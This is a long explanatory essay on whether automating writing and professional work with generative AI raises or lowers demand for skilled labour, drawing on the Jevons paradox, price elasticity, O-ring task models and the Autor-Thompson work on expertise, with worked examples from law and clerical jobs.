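# Does automating routine writing and professional work expand or shrink demand for skilled human labour?

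## What the question asks and the economics it needs

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Professionals use it for a growing share of their paid work, such as contracts, reports, translations and programs. Economists disagree about how this affects demand for skilled workers. A tool that saves time can reduce the number of workers an employer needs. It can also make the work so much cheaper or better that buyers want more of it and the employer hires more people.

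If a law firm buys software that cuts a lawyer's document review for a case from ten hours to one, it could handle the same cases with fewer lawyers. Or it could lower its price and attract clients who used to go without. The lawyer could instead spend the nine spare hours on strategy, and the client might happily pay the old bill for a better-argued case. The client could also buy the software and do the review in-house. The software saves the same amount of time in each scenario, but its effect on hiring differs.

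In May 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the hopeful view that if 90 per cent of a job is automated, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans tested this remark using the example of a lawyer freed from document review. He wrote that the remaining work may grow to fill the lawyer's day, but there may also be less legal work and fewer lawyers needed.

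Large law firms expect the first outcome. Robert Couture interviewed managers at ten of the hundred largest American firms for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms’ Business Models*. One system had cut the time a junior lawyer needed to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes, yet none of the ten firms expected to need fewer lawyers. But these are forecasts and intentions from people with a stake in the answer, given at an early stage of adoption.

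### Four kinds of demand

Some of the disagreement is about what people mean by "demand". When software does nine-tenths of a task such as document review, demand for human work on that task falls almost by definition. Demand for reviews can rise at the same time, because a company that used to pay for a review of only its largest contracts may now have all of them reviewed.

Demand for the profession depends on how much of the job the task made up, and intuition is a poor guide to that. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, analysed invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. Document review took 4.1 per cent of the hours at firms with more than a thousand lawyers, and 3.6 per cent at the rest. Had software removed nine-tenths of it, the largest firms would have lost less than 4 per cent of their billed hours. (The task had once been bigger.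 Firms had already passed much of it to contract lawyers, whom the invoices leave out.)

A count from one employer or one occupation cannot show whether demand for skilled labour as a whole is growing or shrinking. Couture's law firms were adding data scientists and AI engineers, so a firm can need fewer hours of legal work but more hours of skilled work overall. A programmer whom one company no longer hires may find a job at a smaller one, and a company that expands with AI may only be taking customers from a rival that shrinks.

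### Headcount, hiring, pay and hours

Economists define labour demand as the amount of human work employers want at a given wage. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from headcount, hiring, pay and hours, which may not move together.

Hiring can fall without a measurable change in headcount. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms, some of which adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot earlier than others because their software contracts came up for review sooner. After a year, adoption had cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 per cent, from about 55 people per firm to 39. Departures did not rise, and technical headcount did not measurably change. The average firm employed 8,000 people, so 16 fewer hires a quarter made little difference to its total workforce, though they matter a good deal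 to people looking for a first job.

Pay and headcount can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations that computers changed over roughly four decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 per cent while their employment fell 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 per cent while their employment grew 175 per cent. The outcomes differed because computers changed each job's expertise threshold, meaning the skill a worker needs to do every task that remains in the job. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing of goods and left counting and shelving, which many more people could do.

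Two occupations are weak evidence, and the growth of online retail would have increased the number of inventory clerks anyway. Autor and Thompson have better evidence, which covers 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. So a rise in lawyers' pay would not show that firms wanted more lawyers.

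Hours are the hardest of the four to observe. As Gans points out, payroll records don't change when a salaried engineer spends the time AI saves on polishing a favourite tool, or when one starts working evenings.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Technology usually changes a job piece by piece, because a job is a bundle of tasks. In Autor and Thompson's example, a plumber also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the problem to the customer. An exposure measure estimates how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up.

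*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a project led from OpenAI, produced the most widely cited exposure scores. It used O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model, judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. In the main score, a task counts in full if the model alone would achieve this, and as half a task if extra software would first have to be built around the model. By this measure, about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half.

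The 19 per cent figure depends heavily on how one counts additional software that did not yet exist. In the human ratings, only 3 per cent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone. When that software was counted in full, up to 49 per cent had half or more of their tasks exposed.

None of these numbers is a forecast of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues stated that their measure does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. The lawyer's document review would count as exposed in every version of the example above. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that counting exposed tasks overstates displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

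The scores also go out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposure scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental with physical work. This is a serious problem for ranking occupations by these scores, since the ranking may reflect the choice of model. A list of tasks also leaves out much of what makes someone good at a job, such as trust or a sense of what a client really wants. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if jobs do not break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

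*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) centres on the difference between what workers could do with AI and what they are doing with it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the 2023 scores with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure across 756 occupational groups. The correlation is 0.64, so the scores account for about 41 per cent of the variation in the observed measure. This makes them a reasonable but rough guide to which occupations to examine.

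### Displacement and reinstatement

Most economists link tasks to labour demand using the framework in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The paper measures labour demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for work. The wage bill equals the value an industry adds multiplied by the share of that value that goes to workers.

Automation moves the two parts in opposite directions. Displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people did, lowers the workers' share. But production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. Either effect can be larger. In this model, "so-so" machines threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. For example, an automated telephone line that replaces a customer-service agent and serves callers slightly worse removes the job but saves little, so output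 hardly grows and little work is created elsewhere.

Reinstatement works in the opposite direction, by creating new tasks for people. One example is web design, which American statistical agencies did not recognise as an occupation before 1990. As reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity shifted towards industry, which used more labour and kept creating new kinds of jobs.

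Reinstatement need not keep pace with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that reinstatement added back 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement added back 0.35 per cent. They infer both from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs do not explain. They also assume competitive markets, so a change in firms' market power would be counted as displacement or reinstatement.

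### Machines, prices and buyers

AI is a substitute for a group of workers if cheaper AI lowers demand for them, and a complement if it raises demand. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of substitutes, and autopilot and pilots as an example of complements. The same tool can be a substitute for one group and a complement to another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a large part of an editorial assistant's skill, so proofreading software helps the professor and competes with the assistant.

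Whether cheaper work leads to more work depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If salt became 20 per cent cheaper, households would buy about as much as before, but if flights did, many people would take an extra trip. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that this elasticity and the number of tasks in a job determine whether exposure to AI leads to hiring or layoffs.

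Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. A baker who saves ten pence on a loaf and takes five pence off the price passes on half. If a firm passes on nothing, an estimate of how many more clients would come at half the price is of little use. Law firms may pass on much less than half. They bill mostly by the hour, and one of Couture's interviewees expected the value of AI to be "built into higher rates". Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, likewise argue that more capable AI will not by default get people the legal outcomes they want for less money.

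### Where the positions part

People who study the question, or argue about it, hold roughly four positions:

- Cheaper professional work creates more of it. The usual reference is the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency in using a resource raises total use of it, because demand grows faster than use per unit falls.
- The tasks left to people gain value, above all the bottleneck tasks, which still need a person and limit the speed or quality of the whole job.
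- AI replaces the people, because it comes to do enough of the job that employers need fewer of them even if output grows.
- Much of the writing was worth little in the first place. Some of it is required output, which people produce because a rule, an employer or a custom demands it, whether or not anyone uses it. Some has only contest value, the value a document has by being better or longer than a rival's.

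These positions are not all mutually exclusive, and somebody could hold one about lawyers and another about translators. Four questions divide them.

1. How much more do buyers want at a lower price? The first position needs a large response, and it needs the savings to reach buyers.
2. Do people remain necessary? If some task still requires a person, through skill, law or a client's preference, cheaper AI can raise that person's value. If AI can do that task too, extra demand for the output may create no extra work for people.
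3. Does the output have value in itself? A second medical opinion may help a patient. A longer grant application wins nothing once every rival's is longer too, and a report that nobody reads could disappear without loss, along with the hours that went into it.
4. Who loses first? An occupation can hold its size while the way into it narrows. In Raymond and Dillon's firms the fall in hiring was concentrated among junior staff in roles that consist mostly of coding, and the number of experienced software engineers hired held steady. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) sets out the longer-term worry: employers who stop hiring beginners will later run short of the experienced people they still need.

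## The case that cheaper professional work creates more of it

The best-known argument that cheaper work creates more work began as an argument about coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make Britain burn more coal, rejecting the common hope that they would make its supply last longer.

Jevons reasoned that an industry's coal use is the number of its works multiplied by the tons each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same amount of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper, buyers want more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the efficient ones save. In Scotland, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, while the total burned rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more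 than thirtyfold. Efficiency was only one cause of this growth, and the writer Jevons quotes on the iron trade credits it with "some part" of it.

Jevons based the principle on how new machinery affects labour. He wrote that it throws people out of work "for the moment", but that the cheaper products sell so well that employment eventually grows. He gave the example of seamstresses, who often earned more once they had sewing machines.

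In *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (April 2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, applies the idea to lawyers, accountants and consultants. He argues that AI lowers the cost of some of their tasks, cheaper services attract more buyers, and the number of firms and workers in these fields grows. He expects some of the new firms to be start-ups run by recent graduates, who can now compete with established firms on certain tasks.

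This is a short piece of market commentary from a company that sells investments, and its evidence is thin. Slok labels the chart of his main claim "Illustration". The data he does give show falling unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses, and neither series is about law or accounting. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, objected that graduates founding companies is not the same as law firms hiring associates, and asked whether most of the demand for legal memos and financial models was already being met. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Slok was saying there was "zero evidence of job losses because of AI". Even if he is right, an absence of losses doesn't show that AI is creating professional jobs.

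A fuller version comes from a legal scholar at New York University. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, describes four mechanisms by which AI could expand legal work:

1. Lower costs bring in clients who could not afford a lawyer before.
2. They also bring out a large stock of legal problems that people now handle badly or leave alone.
3. Standards rise. Once technology makes thorough work easy, clients and courts expect it, and the time saved goes into quality.
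4. AI creates new tasks, such as writing prompts, checking its output for errors and overseeing its ethical use.

### Latent demand

The first two mechanisms rely on latent demand, which appears only at a lower price. A family may put off writing wills because of the fee, and a company may pay for a review of only its largest contracts.

The unmet need is large. Chang cites the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, as finding that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds receive nearly two million requests a year and turn away 49 per cent of them. Chang also cites a podcast, a weaker source, for the claim that 77 per cent of potential legal demand does not show up in the market at present prices, which would make the full market more than four times its current size.

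People who need a lawyer add to demand only if somebody pays for one. Chang concedes that a poor family may still be unable to afford a lawyer whose fee falls from $250 an hour to $25, and expects legal-aid clinics to buy much of the work instead. If AI cuts the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80 per cent, a clinic with a fixed budget can defend five tenants for what it used to spend on one. This would help the four additional tenants but create no extra work for lawyers, because five cases at a fifth of the hours take as long as one case did before.

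### When more work means more workers

The clinic is a special case of a general condition. Total human labour is the number of hours each piece of work takes, multiplied by the number of pieces that buyers want. Set the hours, the price and the number of pieces at 1 before AI arrives. Suppose that AI then cuts the human hours per piece to h and the price falls to p. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant, ε, buyers now want p^(−ε) pieces, and total labour becomes:

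h × p^(−ε)

If a contract review that used to take ten hours of a lawyer's time now takes four (h = 0.4), clients must buy two and a half times as many reviews to keep lawyers as busy as before. Whether they do depends on the elasticity and on how much of the saving reaches them. The table shows total labour as a multiple of its level before AI.

| Elasticity (ε) | All of the saving reaches buyers (p = 0.4) | Half of it does (p = 0.7) |
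|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.68 |
| 2.6 | 4.33 | 1.01 |

If law firms pass the whole saving on to clients, lawyers' total hours stay the same when the price elasticity of demand is exactly 1, however large the saving. Their hours fall by 37 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 58 per cent at 1.5.

The condition is much harder to meet when firms pass on only part of the saving to clients. If firms keep half of it and the elasticity is 1.5, clients still buy about 70 per cent more reviews, but lawyers' hours fall by about a third. The break-even elasticity is then about 2.6 (the logarithm of h divided by the logarithm of p).

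Prices can also fall less than hours even when nobody keeps the saving as profit, because a law firm still has to pay for offices, insurance and now AI software. If lawyers' time makes up 60 per cent of the price and other costs don't change, passing on the whole saving lowers the price only to 64 per cent of its original level. Lawyers' hours then grow only if the elasticity of demand exceeds 2.

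Chang gives a reason to expect firms to pass on little of their savings to clients. A lawyer who does ten hours' work in one delivers ten times as much value per hour, so clients should be willing to pay a premium rate. Chang therefore expects firms to compete more on quality than on price. That may be right, but it weakens the first two mechanisms, which depend on smaller bills.

The third and fourth mechanisms don't depend on smaller bills, because they raise h, the hours each job takes. If clients come to expect a more searching review, and somebody has to check the software's output, a job that could take four hours may take eight. Clients would then have to buy only a quarter more reviews to keep lawyers' total hours the same. But they would still be paying for most of the old hours on each job, so they would have to think the extra thoroughness was worth the money.

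A similar condition applies within a single job. In the model from *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a worker who gets better at a task spends more time on it only if demand for that task is elastic. If the job requires a fixed amount of each task, the worker finishes sooner and moves on to something else.

### How strongly buyers respond

The argument therefore requires a measured elasticity for legal, accounting, writing or translation services, but very few good estimates exist. Economists can use supermarket scanner data to measure precisely how a 5 per cent cut in the price of canned tomatoes affects sales, but they have nothing comparable for law, accounting or graphic design, according to the technology site Silicon Canals. The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data.

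Legal Evolution (2018) reports that the price of legal services in the United States rose faster than consumer prices in general, while their share of the consumer basket fell from 0.435 per cent in 1987 to 0.245 per cent in 2016. If households bought almost the same amount of legal help whatever it cost, rising prices would have pushed that share up. The fall is what one would expect if the price elasticity of demand were above 1, but it is indirect evidence and not an estimate, because household incomes and other spending also changed over those three decades. People who give up lawyers when fees rise may also not come back when fees fall, and the consumer basket excludes companies' legal spending.

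Economists have better measurements of the "rebound" in energy, the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. The Jevons paradox requires a rebound above 100 per cent, and most estimates are well below that. A review by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, which Chang cites, puts the usual figure at 20 to 40 per cent, with another 20 to 30 per cent in oil markets through wider price effects. In the contract example, a rebound of 40 per cent would leave labour at 0.64, close to the result for an elasticity of 0.5. Professional services may have a larger rebound if they have more latent demand than heating or petrol, but nobody has shown how much larger.

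The employment record is more encouraging. GlobeSt summarises an argument by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* that technology made software and professional services more productive while employment in them grew, because demand grew faster than productivity. In Apollo's *Excel and Jevons Paradox* (2026), Slok adds that the number of accountants rose after spreadsheets spread. American manufacturing employment, however, fell once demand was saturated. Automation and foreign competition helped to cut it from 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026. Growth in a profession also does not show how elastic demand for its work is, because a richer economy buys more professional work even at unchanged prices. The economist James Bessen's work on older industries suggests that demand becomes less elastic as a market matures.

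Law shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Chang argues that computerised legal research, which arrived in 1973, led lawyers to research more thoroughly, and that word processors led them to write longer documents. Legal services did grow quickly in those years, from 0.53 per cent of American private employment in 1970 to 1.15 per cent in 1990.

Reshef and Slattery (2026), in *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, attribute this growth to changes in the law. From the mid-1960s Congress passed major statutes on civil rights, the environment, workplace safety and consumer protection. The number of statutes that make a losing defendant pay the winner's lawyer rose from 58 to 184. Lawyers' wages rose by about 60 per cent relative to other people's over the same two decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients came because law was getting cheaper. An earlier version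 of the paper, Reshef and Slattery (2024), examined technology directly and found that it was not an important cause. Legal services' share of employment was stable from 1990 to 2015, even though electronic discovery, another of Chang's precedents, arrived during that period. So legal technology did not shrink the profession relative to the workforce, but there is little evidence that it caused the expansion.

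Chang also argues that if AI makes regulations cheaper to comply with, legislators may write more of them, and the new rules will create legal work. Reshef and Slattery's evidence supports the claim that more law leads to more lawyers, but it is still a conjecture that cheaper compliance leads to more law.

### Coal and sailing ships

Even a high elasticity shows only that people will buy more contracts, reports and translations. Jevons showed that coal use rose, and the closest counterpart to coal here is AI. Technology executives who invoke the paradox usually mean that people will use more AI as it gets cheaper. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in 2025 that "we will see its use skyrocket". Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, suggest that such talk could be a "sleight-of-hand", an indirect way to signal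 that AI will displace a lot of human labour.

The paradox isn't guaranteed even for AI. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how use responds to price in the market for tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. They compared daily price changes among companies offering the same model and found a short-run elasticity just above 1. Some of that response must come from customers switching suppliers, which doesn't add to total use, and the researchers doubt that the paradox operates across the market in the short run. Over longer periods, though, customers may build new products around cheaper AI. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the paradox to automated evaluation, warns that the analogy "should not be converted into a law". An organisation may have few further uses for the output, or reviewing it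 may cost more than automation saves.

Slok applies Jevons's argument about coal to workers. AI lets a lawyer do more in an hour, much as a better furnace did more with a ton of coal. The comparison is fair as long as each extra contract takes some of a lawyer's time. But unlike Jevons's furnaces, which always needed coal, a client with good enough software may not need a lawyer.

*The Coal Question* also predicted that a more efficient engine would quickly push sailing ships into "a subordinate rank", and that hand labour would be "still further replaced by mechanical labour". People would ship more goods, but on steamships. Automation could likewise increase demand for a profession's work, as Jevons expected for coal, or displace it, as he expected for sailing ships.

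Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, state the two conditions together: demand for the work must be sensitive to price, and technology must be a poor replacement for human skill. In their example, an office produces ten reports from ten units of software and ten units of analysts' time. If the two are hard to substitute for each other, doubling the power of the software raises output to 13.3 reports. Their formula implies that the office could never produce more than 20 without more analyst time, however good the software became, so a large rise in demand would mean hiring. If software can easily replace analysts, the same upgrade yields 14.8 reports, and the office can meet any further demand by buying more software.

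An occupation can move from the first case to the second as AI improves. Narayanan and Pace model this by letting AI become a closer substitute for human work over time. AI can't take over the market while it is a poor substitute, however cheap it gets. Once it is a close substitute, each further price cut raises its share of buyers' spending.

In the contract example, with an elasticity of 1.5 and full pass-through, clients buy nearly four times as many reviews. Lawyers' total hours rise by 58 per cent, but only if every review still takes a lawyer four hours. If software handles half of the additional reviews without a lawyer, total hours are 99 per cent of the old level.

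People with latent demand for legal help may be especially likely to turn directly to software, because they are not paying a lawyer now. Chang cites research on AI tools that already give legal information directly to people who represent themselves. A tenant who uses one to write to her landlord gets help she could not afford before, but this creates no work for lawyers unless the landlord hires one to reply.

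## The case that the tasks left to people become more valuable

Extra demand for contracts or reports creates work for people only if part of each one still needs a person. Several economists argue that this part often becomes more valuable when software does the rest, which gives employers a reason to keep skilled workers and pay them more.

The economist Michael Kremer set out the idea in 1993 in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development", named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model a product takes many steps, and one bad step ruins it. If there are ten steps and workers get each one right 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the products work. At 99 per cent, about 90 per cent do. Small improvements in each step therefore make a large difference to output. David Autor applied this to computers in 2015, in a passage quoted in the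 review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). He argued that a machine that makes some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

Gans and Goldfarb used Kremer's idea to model a single job, and Imas sets out the model's equations. The job has n tasks, and its output is the product of the tasks' qualities. A worker divides h hours among the tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. If the employer rents a machine to do a task at a fixed quality, θ, the worker spends the time saved on the other tasks.

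Suppose a lawyer reviews documents, researches the law, plans strategy and advises the client. She has four hours, spends one on each task and does each at quality 1, so her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over the review and the research, also at quality 1. She now has two hours each for strategy and advice, which doubles the quality of both and raises output to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Since the software does its tasks no better than she did, the whole gain comes from the extra attention she gives to the other two, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

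The machine can even be somewhat worse than the worker. If the employer automates k of the n tasks, output rises when

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

where ah/n is the quality the worker achieved on each task before. For the lawyer, the software must reach a quality of 0.42 if it takes over one task, 0.5 if it takes over two and 0.63 if it takes over three. The table shows her job's output at different levels of machine quality.

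| Tasks automated | Quality 0.5 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.19 | 2.37 | 4.74 | 9.48 |
| Two | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Three | 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| All four | 0.06 | 1 | 16 | 256 |

With poor software, automating one task helps slightly, but automating three cuts output in half because poor work on some tasks lowers the value of the rest. If the software is as good as the lawyer was when she did all four tasks, a firm that automated all of them would get a quarter of the output it gets by keeping her on one or two. To replace her on the last task without losing output, the software would have to match what she does in four hours rather than one. A firm might accept a worse result to save her salary, but the software would still have to be much better than it needed to be for the first task.

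Adoption can also be sudden when output depends on the qualities of different tasks multiplied together. Suppose renting the software for one task costs as much as 1.4 units of output. With software of quality 1, automating a single task adds only 1.37 units, so the firm doesn't do it. Automating two tasks adds 3 units and costs 2.8, so the firm gains by automating both at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt tools in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. A few years of little automation in an occupation would then be weak evidence that the next few will be similar.

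For the same reason, averaging exposure across tasks can mislead. An index that counts tasks would rate the lawyer's job as half exposed, whether the software quadrupled her output or ruined it. Averaging quality can mislead too. If the software did the review at quality 1.9 and the research at 0.1, its average quality would still be 1, but output would be 1.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.76, lower than before she had any help. Imas gives the example of a management consultant, whose exposure score is high but whose research, analysis, slides and client meetings all depend on one another. AI could do much of the analysis and make the consultant more valuable.

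The weakest assumption in the model is that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer may plan a better case in two hours than in one, but probably not one twice as good. If quality grew with the square root of time instead, automating two tasks would raise her output to 2, not 4, and the software would need a quality of about 0.7 for the firm to break even. If an hour was already enough for a simple case, the extra hour would add nothing, and the firm could handle more cases or employ fewer lawyers instead. Data on this would help more than further theory. Gans wants researchers to record how workers spend their time before and after they adopt AI, and to measure the quality of the tasks that remain.

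### Who can still do the job

Pay also depends on how many people can do the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), rank tasks by the expertise they require and assume that a worker can do any task up to their level but none above it. In their model, every job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do but machines cannot. The hardest task that hasn't been automated sets the job's expertise threshold.

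In the model, machines become able to do expert tasks from easiest to hardest. As they take over the easier parts of a job, its workers get more done and their pay rises. Once machines can do the hardest part, only generic tasks are left, so pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Employment jumps because anyone can now do the job. As automation continues, workers gradually move to other occupations.

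To test this, Autor and Thompson needed to measure expertise without judging each job themselves, so they measured how rare the words in each task's description were. Specialists coin terms for things they discuss often and other people seldom do, so a task described in rare, specialised words probably needs expertise. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times less common than "color". They scored every task in the US government's occupational handbooks of 1977 and 2018, then used a language model to match tasks that had similar meanings but different wording. This showed which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept and gained. File clerks, for instance, stopped punching cards and started entering data into computers.

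The measure accounts for about a third of the differences in pay across all occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018. But it is crude. Among managers, the occupations with higher scores tend to pay less, because vague descriptions of executives' tasks, such as "improve efficiency", make their work look less expert than it is.

As the first section reported, a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise went with 18 per cent higher wages. A typical change was much smaller. When an occupation's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by a little under 2 per cent and its employment fell by about 5 per cent relative to other occupations, though the plausible range for the fall in employment is roughly 1 to 9 per cent. If the 5 per cent estimate is right, employers' total spending on wages in such an occupation fell by about 3 per cent.

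The number of tasks also matters. When an occupation's set of tasks grew by 10 per cent with no change in expertise, pay rose by about 3 per cent and employment by about 14 per cent. Employment therefore rose far more when people gained new tasks than when the mix of existing tasks became harder.

The two clerical occupations from the first section show the difference in dollars. The last column is the number of workers multiplied by their average hourly pay, or roughly what it costs to employ all of them for an hour.

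| Occupation | Workers, 1980 to 2018 | Real hourly pay | Cost of one hour's work by all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 | $21.2 million to $20.2 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 | $7.7 million to $18.4 million |

Software made accounting clerks' remaining work harder and better paid, yet employers spent about 5 per cent less on these clerks in 2018 than in 1980. Over the same period, spending on inventory clerks more than doubled, even though their work became easier and their pay fell. Measured by the wage bill, as Acemoglu and Restrepo measure it, demand moved towards inventory clerks, although pay alone would suggest that it moved towards accounting clerks.

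Autor and Thompson attribute the fall in the number of accounting clerks to a shortage of people qualified for the harder job. They acknowledge that another explanation is plausible: software made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer clerks to do all the bookkeeping they wanted. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand for every occupation's output is elastic.

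The second explanation also deserves serious consideration because the model doesn't explain why half a million clerks' jobs disappeared. In the model, the hardest task in a job determines who can enter it, so removing easy tasks doesn't change who qualifies. Anybody who could reconcile difficult accounts in 1980 could still do so after software took over the filing. The model therefore predicts that employment in such a job falls only relative to jobs that have become easier. The data measure the average difficulty of tasks, which rises when easy ones go even if the job is no harder to enter. Perhaps many offices had employed some clerks who did only the simple work, and those clerks lost their jobs.

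Rising average pay can also be misleading, because the average goes up when the lowest-paid clerks leave, even if nobody gets a pay rise. Autor and Thompson think that both the mix of workers and the pay for a given worker changed, but they could not confidently separate the two effects.

Autor and Thompson came closer to showing cause and effect by looking at routine tasks, which made up two-thirds of the tasks that occupations lost. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay later rose in occupations whose average expertise would have risen and fell in those where it would have fallen, by similar amounts. This is good evidence for the effect on pay, but the evidence for an effect on employment is weaker. That effect does not appear in the full sample and becomes clear only when they exclude four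 occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office-machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. They think it almost certain that a combination of automation and foreign trade caused the collapse. The test also omits typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because all their tasks counted as routine and they had no remaining tasks to score. The framework therefore works best for jobs that survive as a mix of tasks, and explains little about jobs that machines take over almost entirely.

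Autor and Thompson expect AI to move professional work in both directions. It may make a few people's expertise more valuable and everyone else's less valuable, and it may let more people with suitable training and AI tools do work in law, health care and software that used to be closed to them. The second outcome would be good for the newcomers, but if the inventory clerks are a guide, it would mean more jobs at lower pay, and the lawyers and programmers already in those fields would see it as a loss.

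### Employers can redraw the job

In the models so far, the remaining tasks stay together in one job, but an employer can also divide them differently. Gans gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist reads images and advises other doctors, while a technical employee checks the quality of the imaging software. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could create a broader job that combines advising doctors with overseeing the software. Or it could have a senior clinician only advise and a specialist only oversee the software. Whether the technology rewards versatility or specialisation would therefore depend on how the hospital divides the work.

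*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how employers divide tasks into jobs. A job's wage reflects its most expert task, so an employer who gives a senior lawyer filing to do pays a senior lawyer's rate for it. Splitting the work also has a cost, because whoever receives a half-finished case must reconstruct what the last person did. Employers set the boundaries of jobs where these costs balance.

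AI can shift that balance in either direction. A machine with a standard interface tends to split a job because someone else can easily take over from it, whereas one that works well only when used by someone who knows the case tends to widen the job. AI that summarises a file for the next person makes work easier to hand over, so it could lead a firm to reorganise its staff without automating any of their tasks.

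In one of the model's results, keeping a job's tasks bundled together preserves the top job but eliminates the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law partner who used to send research to a junior could do it with software and keep the whole case. The partner's job would survive, perhaps at higher pay, but the junior's would be lost. Someone who studied only partners would conclude that AI complements lawyers and would miss the loss of junior jobs.

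Redesign also makes past estimates harder to use, because estimates that hold job boundaries fixed leave out part of what happens to workers. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans concluded that the direction of this error can't be predicted, so exposure scores may either overstate or understate the harm to jobs.

### The last ten per cent

The best-known version of the optimistic case is Amodei's remark, from the first section, that everyone will do the 10 per cent of a job that is left. He heads Anthropic, which sells software that automates such work, and he made the remark at a company event for the financial industry. Gans notes that it sounded more hopeful than his earlier warnings about white-collar job losses.

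In the O-ring model, when nine of a job's ten equal tasks are automated at the worker's old quality, output rises tenfold because the worker puts all ten hours into the last task. That fits the remark, but it also shows that the remark depends on a large increase in demand. Clients must bring ten times as many cases to keep every lawyer busy or, if the gain is in quality instead, be willing to pay for all of the improvement.

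If clients do neither, the remaining work can gain value while most of the people who did it are no longer needed. The elasticity condition from the previous section still applies, however much workers focus on the remaining tasks.

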